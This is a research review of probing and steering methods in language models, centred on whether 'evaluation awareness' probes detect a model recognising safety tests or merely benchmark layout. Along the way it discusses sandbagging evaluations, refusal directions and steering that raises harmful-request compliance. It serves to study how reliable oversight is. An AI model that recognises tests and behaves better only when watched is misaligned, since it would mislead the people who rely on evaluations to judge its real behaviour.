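Each rule was tested on new texts or images by replacing the hidden state under the first prompt with its mapped version and letting the model answer. The tests covered three language models and three vision-language models, with six datasets.

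Adding one vector, the difference between the two average hidden states, accounted for the largest share of the change. It also changed behaviour substantially, even though adding the same vector to every item leaves the distances between them, and so their silhouette score, unchanged. The affine map was the first rule to nearly reproduce the arrangement of items under the second prompt. Behaviour also moved closer to the target as the rules became more flexible.

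Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a vision-language model photographs but asked "What is the capital of France?", and it answered "Paris". They then mapped its hidden states towards those for the question about how many people were in the image. With the added vector, the model answered "two" for one photograph after another, so the vector had conveyed that the answer should be a number but not which number. With rotation and scaling, the answers varied with the photograph. In five of seven examples, they matched the answers from copying in the counting question's hidden state directly.

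A random disturbance is unlikely to produce the right count for different photographs, so this example is stronger evidence than a general change in style would be. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also fitted their rules on three rewordings of the second prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the rules fitted on rewordings predicted the original prompt's hidden states nearly as well as those fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. That check covers the hidden states but not the model's answers, and the intervention changes only one token at one layer.

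### Directions for format

The main objection to relying on interventions is that format affects behaviour too. Suppose the researcher's direction represents only a benchmark layout, and the model has learned to respond cautiously to numbered questions. Adding the direction would lower agreement from 50% towards 30%, just as a direction representing tests would. Random directions and most shuffled-label directions wouldn't have this effect, so her result would pass those controls even though her explanation was wrong.

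*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the prompts used to build steering directions often have the confounds already described, such as differences in length and answer format. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The two requests also differ in medium and audience.

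A direction can also combine features that the model uses with features it does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each state using only a few features. The model's answers changed far more often when the removed features affected both the probe and the model's output than when they affected only the probe. If a direction mixes test features with layout features, the layout features alone could cause its effect.

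*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how much the answer format can matter. It compared the effects of directions built from contrasting answers with those of random directions of equal length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels, 5.49 with direct answers and 4.71 with opaque ones, but about zero when the labels were reversed. A direction that carried only the meaning of the answer should have worked with reversed labels too, and one that carried only the label should have had a clearly negative effect. The near-zero result suggests that the two influences roughly cancelled, although averaging over models and contrasts could also have masked effects of opposite sign.

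Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar.

Some researchers test an intervention against a specific alternative explanation. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) checked whether its direction for analogies merely made a model write more simply. On creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies, the steered text contained more of them and grew from 49 to 57 tokens. This is evidence against a general shift to simpler text, though length is only a rough measure of complexity. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tests whether a direction's effect depends on the format of the prompts used to build it, by comparing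 directions for the same concept built from open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice prompts.

The researcher could use her two-by-two design in the same way. She would build one direction from tests and non-tests that share a layout, and another from benchmark and conversational layouts where neither prompt is a test. She would then add each direction, at equal strength, to the hidden state as the model processes everyday prompts. If the layout direction lowers agreement as much as the test direction, she can't attribute the drop to the concept of a test. If only the test direction lowers it, and still does when she builds it from other wordings, layout is no longer a good explanation.

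## Whether evaluation-awareness scores measure the concept or the prompt

If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better during it than afterwards, the test is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. Several groups have looked for this recognition in hidden states, and their probes separate test prompts from everyday ones. Researchers disagree about what the probes detect. Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions or maths problems in a fixed layout, while everyday prompts are usually loosely written requests. A probe could therefore separate the two by format alone, without detecting whether the model recognises a test.

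### The case that models represent testing

Nguyen and colleagues built the direction that several later studies reuse. They wrote 203 two-choice questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each question with each answer filled in. The direction is the average hidden state at the answers that imply a test minus the average at those that don't.

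On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of how much models know about their own circumstances, this direction separated the half labelled as tests from the half labelled as real use with an AUROC of 0.816. This shows some transfer to new prompts, but the test half consists of multiple-choice questions, so it shares a layout with the 203 questions. With a threshold chosen on the 400 prompts, the direction also did well on several other collections, including maths and science benchmarks as tests and requests to ChatGPT as real use. It labelled 100% of an insider-trading evaluation as test-like, 94.2% of a sandbagging evaluation and 80.6% of a role-playing one, but only 37.0% of a set of short prompts that give a model a reason to lie.

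Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, at the layer where that distance was largest. They found that scores rose with model size and described the rise as a power law that could forecast evaluation awareness in future models.

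In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models and sampled sizes more densely within each family. The best-layer AUROC was above 0.5 in every model, ranging from 0.586 to 0.873, but it didn't rise steadily with size. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which was right only 50.8% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

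Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the 400 prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, no model reproduced much of the rest, and the prompts were less predictable to every model than a comparison set. These results make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out an effect of prompt layout.

These three studies use the same 203 questions and the same 400 scoring prompts, so they can't count as independent confirmations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* provides a more independent test. Its direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that name either a real user or an AI evaluator, and was tested on separating real chat requests from questions in a benchmark of model honesty. The best-layer AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, and random-probe controls didn't match it. But at some layers the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction ranked the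 prompts the wrong way round.

### Warning signs in the positive results

Nguyen and colleagues trained six kinds of probe, including an unintended control built from true-or-false questions about ordinary facts, such as whether cells are the complex units of life. Its AUROC on the 400 prompts was 0.795, against 0.816 for the probe built from questions about being tested. Either the two probes' directions share something that has little to do with recognising a test, or the two groups of prompts differ so much that many directions can separate them.

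The random directions in the same study had an AUROC of only 0.517, but this is weaker evidence against that second explanation than it seems. The study chose the best of 80 layers for the real direction, then scored the random directions at that same layer. A fair comparison would have used the best layer for each random direction too.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that prompts classified as tests tended to contain more structured or formatted text. The direction misclassified some prompts from the ordinary-use collections that resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

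One of Manek's results is even harder to interpret as recognition. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored best at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of its 48 layers. According to the paper, layers are numbered from 1 and each hidden state is taken before the layer's attention step. The hidden states at the first layer are therefore token embeddings, which contain no information from other tokens. If the answer token is always the letter A or B, the direction at that layer can only be the embedding of one letter minus the embedding of the other. An AUROC of 0.754 along such a direction can't come from a model recognising a test.

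### The two-by-two test

Devbunova tested the layout explanation directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the hidden state of the last token. Her design crosses two contexts, evaluation and ordinary use, with two formats, benchmark and conversational:

- The benchmark-style evaluation prompts are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three widely used benchmarks.
- The conversational ordinary prompts are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.
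- For ordinary prompts in benchmark format, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- The conversational evaluation prompts are opening turns from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue.

Before matching, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. She sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This removes most of the length difference in the usual comparison between benchmark questions and chat. The matching doesn't cover the other two cells, where the rewrites were slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

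The table shows the percentage of prompts in each cell that her probes labelled as evaluation at layer 24. The results were almost the same at the other layers she reports.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | ShareGPT messages | ShareGPT rewritten as benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

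The probe in the first row, trained in the usual way, responded to benchmark layout rather than formal style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in formal, academic language but kept them as free-form requests, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes added answers to the multiple-choice questions. When Devbunova removed them, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe labelled as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the added answers can't explain the result.

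The probe may still be detecting evaluation awareness. People rarely ask an assistant for help by writing a question with four lettered options, so a person shown one of the rewrites might also guess that it came from a test. Devbunova labelled the rewrites by where their content came from, but the model had only the text. The 94.5% result therefore shows that benchmark layout is enough to trigger the probe, but not whether it does so directly or by making the model treat the prompt as a test.

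The 0% for MuTual has a similar weakness. The opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence that anyone is testing the model, so even a perfect detector of when the model recognises a test might not flag it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports an apparently opposite result. When the prompts changed format, the models themselves largely failed to identify tests, with a best AUROC of 0.622 in the paper's two-by-two design. But a probe trained on the original format kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The paper takes this as evidence that changing the format affects behaviour but not the representation.

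Both results can be true, because Devbunova counted the prompts that scored above a fixed threshold, while AUROC measures ranking. Suppose chat messages score around −4, rewritten messages around 3 and real benchmark questions around 5, with a threshold of 0. The probe would label nearly every rewrite as evaluation, yet it could still rank real benchmark questions above the rewrites almost perfectly. That ranking might reflect the concept of a test or traces left by the model that rewrote the messages.

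### Whether paired training taught the probe the concept

Training on all four cells appears to fix the probe. It then labelled 7.2% of rewritten prompts as evaluation, down from 94.5%, and 100% of MuTual turns, up from 0%. Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label.

A probe that only recognised the source datasets would produce nearly the same numbers. Every evaluation prompt comes from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every ordinary prompt originates in ShareGPT. A probe that identified the source perfectly would label 100% of the first two cells and 0% of the last two as evaluation prompts, compared with the observed 98.5%, 100%, 0% and 7.2%. It could combine cues such as DeepSeek-V3's style in the rewrites and the difference between a line of dialogue and a request to an assistant. The random train–test split can't rule this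 out.

Two results favour the source explanation. First, the paired probe labelled 100% of the MuTual turns in the test set as evaluation, even though an opening line of dialogue gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. Second, Devbunova tested the paired probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to check whether models comply with harmful requests, and it labelled all of them as ordinary use. A malicious user could send the same requests, so this isn't clearly a mistake, but it is odd for a detector of evaluation to flag every fragment of dialogue and none of the safety tests.

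She could test this with small changes to the existing design. She could train on MuTual, test on conversational evaluations from another dataset, and have a different model rewrite the held-out ShareGPT messages. A text-only classifier trained on the same four cells would show how easily words alone identify the sources. If the probe stayed accurate after the change of sources and the text classifier didn't, the concept explanation would become much more plausible.

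### One evaluation wording, three scaling trends

Noël studied the wording of the prompts used to build the direction, rather than the prompts used to test it. His 36 wrapper pairs match each of six evaluation wordings with each of six ordinary ones. He scored every direction on the same 400 prompts the earlier studies used, by how far its best-layer AUROC was from 0.5.

The table shows three of the 36 pairs on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. All three use the same evaluation wording, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and differ only in the ordinary wording. A score of 0.170 means an AUROC of 0.670, or 0.330 if the direction ranks the prompts in reverse.

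| Ordinary wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first wording would report that evaluation awareness grows with scale, while one who used the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations are positive and 15 are negative. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek report correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within the range of these 36.

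With only four models, random scores would often give both signs too. If each pair were equally likely to give a positive or a negative trend, all six evaluation wordings would produce both signs 83% of the time. Noël therefore repeatedly split the 400 prompts in half and estimated the trends in each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.874 after he adjusted for the smaller number of prompts, so the differences between wrappers are largely repeatable.

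That check varies the scoring prompts but not the models. A trend can repeat across prompts and still reflect peculiarities of four particular checkpoints, so it doesn't show what each wrapper would find in a larger sample of models. The same analysis on two other series gives a more mixed picture:

| Model series | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
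|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Both signs occur in every series, but most wrappers agree on a positive trend, and in OLMo 2 the agreement is fairly strong.

### How many wrappers a comparison needs

The last column of that table comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on who or what does the measuring. Here, each model gets a score for every combination of wrapper and block of scoring prompts, and the method divides the variance of these scores into parts. One part comes from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. In Qwen 2.5, that part is only 0.8% of the total.

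Some of the remaining variance is harmless. If one wrapper raised every model's score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect comparisons between models. The damaging part is the interaction between model and wrapper, which arises when one wrapper ranks model A above model B and another ranks B above A. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison as:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wrapper)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(k × n)]

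Here V is a variance, k is the number of wrappers and n is the number of blocks of scoring prompts. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.80. With one wrapper and one block, he finds a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts raise it only to 0.021, because dividing by n does not reduce the interaction with the wrapper. Unlimited wrappers raise it to 0.541.

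His recommendation of about nine wrappers is optimistic, because nine reach a reliability of 0.80 only if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four Qwen models, but the span is 0.023 after averaging over wrappers. His figures imply that the model-by-wrapper interaction variance is roughly 47 times V(model) and the model-by-prompt interaction variance roughly 3.5 times, so nine wrappers with his four blocks would give a reliability of only about 0.14. When he analysed the two halves of each wrapper pair as separate choices, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation wordings. In OLMo 2, the models differ enough for ten wrappers to suffice without the optimistic assumption.

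Published descriptions also leave out details that affect the score. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the earlier papers' descriptions. The versions differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, and a change in line endings alone once reversed the sign of a main result during his project. Chaudhary and colleagues had similarly found that the score of one 20-billion-parameter model varied substantially across three chat templates.

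### Why the floor is above chance

Among the 400 scoring prompts, word counts separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, and length did so with 0.595. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, many of them about other prompts, while the ordinary ones are real user requests. Because the two sets differ so much, even a direction unrelated to testing will usually separate them to some extent.

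Noël gives a short derivation. Let δ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets, and suppose each set has the same total variance. A random direction of length 1 in d dimensions captures, on average, |δ|²/d of the squared difference and 1/d of the total variance. The d cancels, so along a typical random direction:

(gap / standard deviation)² ≈ |δ|² / total variance

If the squared difference is 6% of the total variance, the gap is √0.06, or about 0.25 standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 0.57, ignoring its sign. The formula predicts an average of 0.570 at a single layer, and the random directions he measured averaged 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further, as it does in pure noise.

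He estimated the floor for the published directions by rebuilding each one 200 times with the sign of each question's contribution flipped at random, which swaps the two answers' labels. For the four Qwen 2.5 models he could check, the rebuilt directions' scores were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as Manek's published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published distance was 0.190, while the floor averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout.

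The prompt layout matters because Manek's released code contains two renderings of the prompts, "system" and "user", and doesn't record which produced the published scores. The rendering changes the tokens around each question, which changes the hidden states used to compute both the real and the sign-flipped directions. It can also change how similar the directions are from layer to layer, and the less similar they are, the more chances the search for the best layer has to find a high score. For the smallest Qwen model, the floor was 0.148 under one rendering and 0.206 under the other. The published score of 0.211 is 2.07 standard deviations above the first floor but only 0.18 above the second. One of the four models clears its floor by two standard deviations under the system rendering and two others do under the user rendering, but none does under both.

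Like the shuffled-label directions used as steering controls, sign-flipped directions can stay partly aligned with the real one, and the score doesn't depend on the sign of that alignment. Some of the floor could therefore come from the concept itself, which would make the test too strict. A second control in the same study suggests that this isn't the main reason for the high floor. Noël generated random directions that change gradually from one layer to the next, as real ones do. For the published directions, the floor from this control was indistinguishable from the sign-flipped one. However, the random directions become dissimilar too quickly across distant layers, which raises the control's best-layer scores.

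### The comparison with refusal

Noël applied the same kind of floor to refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions that Andy Arditi and colleagues published. A bag-of-words classifier also separates these prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, and length reaches 0.799. Across both concepts, only three of the 11 model-concept pairs he tested cleared their floor by two standard deviations.

This shows that the problem isn't confined to evaluation awareness, but it also limits what we can conclude from a failure. Researchers have used directions like the one in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) to change whether models refuse. If a concept with that kind of support often fails the floor test, failing it is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. The refusal scores are also close to the maximum AUROC of 1, which leaves little room above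 the floor however well the real direction works.

### What survives

The scaling result from Chaudhary and colleagues holds after the one correction that Noël could apply, which is to subtract the contribution of searching for the best layer. That contribution makes up about 30% of the typical score in their data but hardly grows with model size, so subtracting it lowers the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

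The result is still modest. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.83, even if models from the same family count as independent. The correction covers the search over layers but not sign-flipped directions, because covering those would have required rerunning all 15 models. It also leaves the wording of the 203 questions unchanged. Noël adds that two of the score files released with the earlier studies have their rows and columns swapped relative to the rest, and that the sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement the researchers intended.

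Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high. They linked these scores to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. In Noël's data, small Qwen models outscore large ones under 18 of the 36 wrapper pairs. Such contamination should affect a model under every wrapper, so high scores under one wrapper aren't good evidence of it.

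Manek's main claim, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, is less secure. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in a typical model and 83% in the most extreme case. Many layers score almost equally well, so small changes can change which one scores highest.

Noël's figures come mainly from four Qwen models, and the share of variance due to the model is 16 times as large in OLMo 2. His wrappers also differ from the yes-or-no questions behind the published directions. A single task text in his wrappers gives nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99, while a single published question gives a cosine of only 0.14. The variance shares from one method may therefore not apply to the other.

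Neither critique shows, or is meant to show, that models fail to represent testing. About 27% of the variance in Noël's directions is common to all 36 wrapper pairs, despite their different wording. This common part could represent the concept of testing, or it could reflect vocabulary that the evaluation wordings share, such as words for watching and grading.

Steering provides some separate evidence. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a second model rated from 0 to 3 how much awareness of being evaluated each answer showed. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Pushing hidden states towards the evaluation side raised the average score by about 0.7 in one model and 0.2 in another. A direction that encoded only benchmark layout would be unlikely to make a model talk about being evaluated. But the prompts used to find this direction contain the word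 "evaluator", so steering may have promoted related words without changing how the model represents its situation. Without steering, a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and in four of the six models the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering towards evaluation raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it by the same amount. We would expect the opposite if the model behaved well because it represented the prompt as a test. Random vectors of matched strength had no such effect, so the direction does affect behaviour, but this comparison can't show whether it represents testing or prompt format.

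### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment needs test prompts and ordinary prompts that differ in meaning but not in length, layout or vocabulary. One way to write them is to give the model a rule that links an arbitrary mark to testing, and to reverse the rule in half of the prompts. A prompt might read, "Blue requests are tests and green requests come from users. This request is blue. Which river runs through Budapest?"

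| Rule in the prompt | This request is blue | This request is green |
|---|---|---|
| Blue requests are tests and green requests come from users | test | not a test |
| Green requests are tests and blue requests come from users | not a test | test |

Taken together, the two test prompts contain the same words as the two ordinary ones, so a classifier that adds up evidence from length, layout or single words cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.5. The label depends on both the rule and the colour, and a model has to combine them to work out whether it is being tested.

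The researcher would build her directions from other prompts that openly announce a test or ordinary use, with at least ten wordings of each, in both benchmark and conversational layouts. After choosing the layer on separate prompts, she would score the directions on the coloured prompts at the last token, when the model has read both the rule and the colour, and compute a sign-flipped floor under the same rendering. She would also ask the model whether each request is a test. If it answers correctly but the directions score no higher than the floor, those directions don't track its recognition of testing, even if they separate benchmarks from chat well.

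If the directions exceed the baseline across several model families, she would add the component they share to the hidden states of ordinary prompts and compare its effect with that of a direction built only from layout. She would measure a behaviour that changes when the model is told openly about a test. If the shared component reproduces that change and the layout direction doesn't, format would no longer be a credible explanation.

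The safety concern is mostly about models inferring that they are being tested, which is different from being told. A further round could replace the coloured marks with indirect evidence, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. People who see only the text would then need to judge which prompts look like tests, since labels based on the source dataset would bring back the problem with MuTual and ShareGPT.

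## How much separation survives controls for length and wording

Evaluation awareness is hard to study because test prompts differ from everyday prompts in many other ways. Studies of scientific subject, reasoning, refusal, truth and deception have the same problem, and each has controlled for a different part of it.

### Unchanged questions in changed prompts

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the broadest claims, based on 11 models from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion). It reports that hidden states for different scientific subjects are linearly separable, and that the separation is sharper for prompts that elicit reasoning or safe behaviour, "even when surface content remains unchanged".

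Saglam and colleagues measure the accuracy of a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two groups. They set its penalty on errors so high that it should make none if a perfect boundary exists, and they call two groups linearly separable if it makes none. With few points, any labels would pass this test, so they dropped two subjects with fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. Every remaining pair of subjects has more than 31,000 abstracts, far too many for a linear boundary to separate random labels perfectly in 5,120 dimensions or fewer.

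Accuracies below 100% are harder to interpret because they are measured on the training points. A least-squares boundary fitted to 40,000 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions would classify about 63% of them correctly.

Saglam and colleagues tested the effect of a reasoning instruction while keeping the question content unchanged. They ran questions from three benchmarks (CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU) through instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, once with and once without the sentence "Think step by step and show all your reasoning before giving the final answer." The final-token hidden states of the two versions were perfectly separable more often than those of two scientific subjects.

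Both sets use the same questions, but every prompt in one set contains the same 15 extra tokens, so a text search for "step by step" would sort the prompts almost perfectly. The experiment rules out the subject and difficulty of the questions as explanations. It doesn't show whether the hidden states reflect a request for reasoning or just the presence of an extra sentence. To distinguish these, the prompts in the other set would need a sentence of the same length that asks for something else.

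Saglam and colleagues also added the difference between the two averages to the final token of a prompt, and the models began to answer step by step. A direction that tracked only length probably wouldn't have that effect. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran the missing kind of control on a different concept, truth. They trained linear probes to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", from false ones, and tested whether the probe's direction changes when the prompt includes an instruction to judge the statement. The instructed version puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Two control versions replace the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", each of which has the same number of tokens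 as the question.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the instruction made the direction nearly perpendicular to the one from bare statements. The control sentences also rotated it a long way, though less. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one from bare statements. Much of the rotation therefore seems to come from the ending of the prompt rather than from the request to judge truth.

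Instructions to judge correctness did improve transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements and 1.0 with instructions. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly on bare statements but reached 0.96 with instructions. Control sentences left transfer about the same as for bare statements. Almost any added text can move hidden states, so a change in position alone is weak evidence that the model has responded to the text's meaning.

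### Subjects and harmful requests

Length can't explain the separation between scientific subjects, because abstracts in every field range from 20 tokens to several hundred, so their lengths overlap too much for a perfect boundary. Average lengths do differ, from 161 tokens in mathematics to 246 in biology. Computer science and electrical engineering, the hardest pair to separate, have nearly the same average length (236 and 238 tokens), but they are also close in subject.

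Vocabulary is the more serious alternative explanation. Saglam and colleagues tested it by masking words that are rare in general English and fitting the classifier again. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at the 10% masking threshold. The other pairs remained well separated up to thresholds of 50% to 60%, which suggests that their separation doesn't depend on a handful of technical terms. But masking leaves in place any common word that one field uses more than another, and the number of masks still indicates how technical a text is. A classifier fitted to word counts from the same masked abstracts would show how much these remaining cues matter.

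The safety data came from WildJailbreak, which contains harmless and harmful requests in two forms. Direct requests average 15 tokens if harmless and 19 if harmful. Disguised requests, which are set inside a story or hypothetical, average 155 and 186, so length alone should distinguish direct from disguised requests almost perfectly.

The evidence on harm itself is better. A six-layer network trained on the final hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct separated harmless from harmful test prompts with an AUROC of 0.981. The baseline is again above 0.5, because 2,000 of the 3,000 harmful test prompts are disguised, compared with 210 of the 1,210 harmless ones. A classifier that detected only the disguise would score 0.75.

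Length is also an unlikely explanation. Disguised harmful prompts were longer than disguised harmless ones in training but shorter in the test set, so a network that relied on length would have ranked them the wrong way round. The direct harmless prompts were designed to have similar keywords to unsafe ones, which partly controls for vocabulary. However, a six-layer network can use curved boundaries, so its score isn't evidence that harm is *linearly* separable.

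### Topic after matching for length

Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests whether a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, separates prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling a fact. The first comparison set competition maths problems from MATH-500 against short factual questions from PopQA. A classifier using only prompt length could tell the two sets apart with an accuracy of about 0.965.

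Pairing each problem with a question of almost the same length left only 20 prompts. Nabi therefore added two larger datasets, GSM8K for reasoning and TriviaQA for recall, and matched the two groups by length in bins 10 tokens wide, which gave 200 prompts of each kind. He recorded the final prompt token's hidden state at all 28 layers and scored every classifier by five-fold cross-validation.

| Classifier on the matched prompts | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors in 400 prompts |
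|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.4875 | 0.4816 | 205 |
| Length only | 0.6475 | 0.6645 | 141 |
| Word frequencies | 0.9600 | 0.9911 | 16 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 1 |

Length alone still does clearly better than chance, presumably because bins this wide leave some difference in length, but it can't account for the hidden states' accuracy of 0.9975. The word-frequency classifier, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the prompts, comes much closer. It classifies 15 fewer of the 400 prompts correctly than the hidden states do.

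Topic could explain nearly all of this separation, because every reasoning prompt is a maths problem and every recall prompt is a trivia question. A probe that recognised mathematics would make almost no errors, whether or not the model represents the difference between reasoning and recall. Matching the lengths doesn't remove the difference in topic, because a 40-token maths problem is still about maths. Nabi acknowledges that the labels remain tied to vocabulary and subject, and limits his claim to the separation of these task groups.

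The results by layer also fit the topic explanation. At the first layer, the difference-of-means direction already has an AUROC of about 0.992, almost the same as that from word frequencies, so the remaining 27 layers can add very little.

Nabi argues against a mixture of cues because a probe free to combine all 1,024 coordinates only matches the difference-of-means direction. If length, topic and task format each had their own direction, he reasons, the full probe should beat any single one. This argument fails when all the cues point to the same label, because the difference between the class means then already combines their effects. And when both classifiers make one error in 400, the full probe could improve by at most that one error.

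He also compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further on maths problems using reinforcement learning. The AUROC stayed at 1.000, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453. This would also make sense if the probes mostly detect topic. There is no reason to expect training on maths problems to remove the difference between maths and trivia, even if it rearranges the model's hidden states.

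A researcher would need the two missing combinations to separate topic from reasoning. One is recall about maths, such as "What do we call a triangle with two equal sides?" The other is reasoning about trivia, such as working out which of two film directors was older when she made her first film. A probe trained on maths reasoning and trivia recall should classify both new kinds of prompt correctly if it tracks reasoning, and get both wrong if it tracks topic.

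### Labels that come from the model's behaviour

Unlike the studies so far, which label a property of the prompt, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* labels how the model responds to it. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions, and its answers were sorted into correct, refused and confabulated (confidently wrong). The paper then tested whether probes could predict the outcome from the final prompt token's hidden state, before the model had produced any of its answer.

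The paper compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. The first used word frequencies. The second used simple features such as length and any year mentioned, the third added the question's subject, and the fourth also added its expected difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prediction | Questions | Best prompt baseline | Hidden states | Gain in points |
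|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, events before the training cutoff | 296 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 153 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 549 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, events after the cutoff | 393 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

For correctness, the differences were within the variation between folds. For refusal against confabulation, the probe beat word frequencies, the strongest baseline on that task, by 7.4 points. Although all 147 refusals concerned events after the cutoff, the gain didn't come from recognising recent events, because it was larger when the comparison included only such events. The probe scores come from the best of 29 layers, which favours the probe slightly.

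The contrast between correctness and refusal is less certain than the table suggests because it depends on who graded the answers. The table uses Qwen3-1.7B's grades of its own answers. With labels from a stricter grader that had web access, the refusal probe's lead over word frequencies fell from 7.7 points to 3.9 (in a rerun with slightly different baselines), while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Word frequencies aren't the strongest baseline for correctness, so the smaller gains in the table may still hold, but the order of the two results could change.

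The refusal probe's direction controls how an answer begins more than whether the model admits that it doesn't know. Qwen's refusals nearly all begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the direction most strongly promotes versions of the word "as". Pushing hidden states along this direction, by about their own length, made 97% of confabulated answers open like a refusal. Only 30% became actual refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those opening words, without changing any hidden state, had much the same effect.

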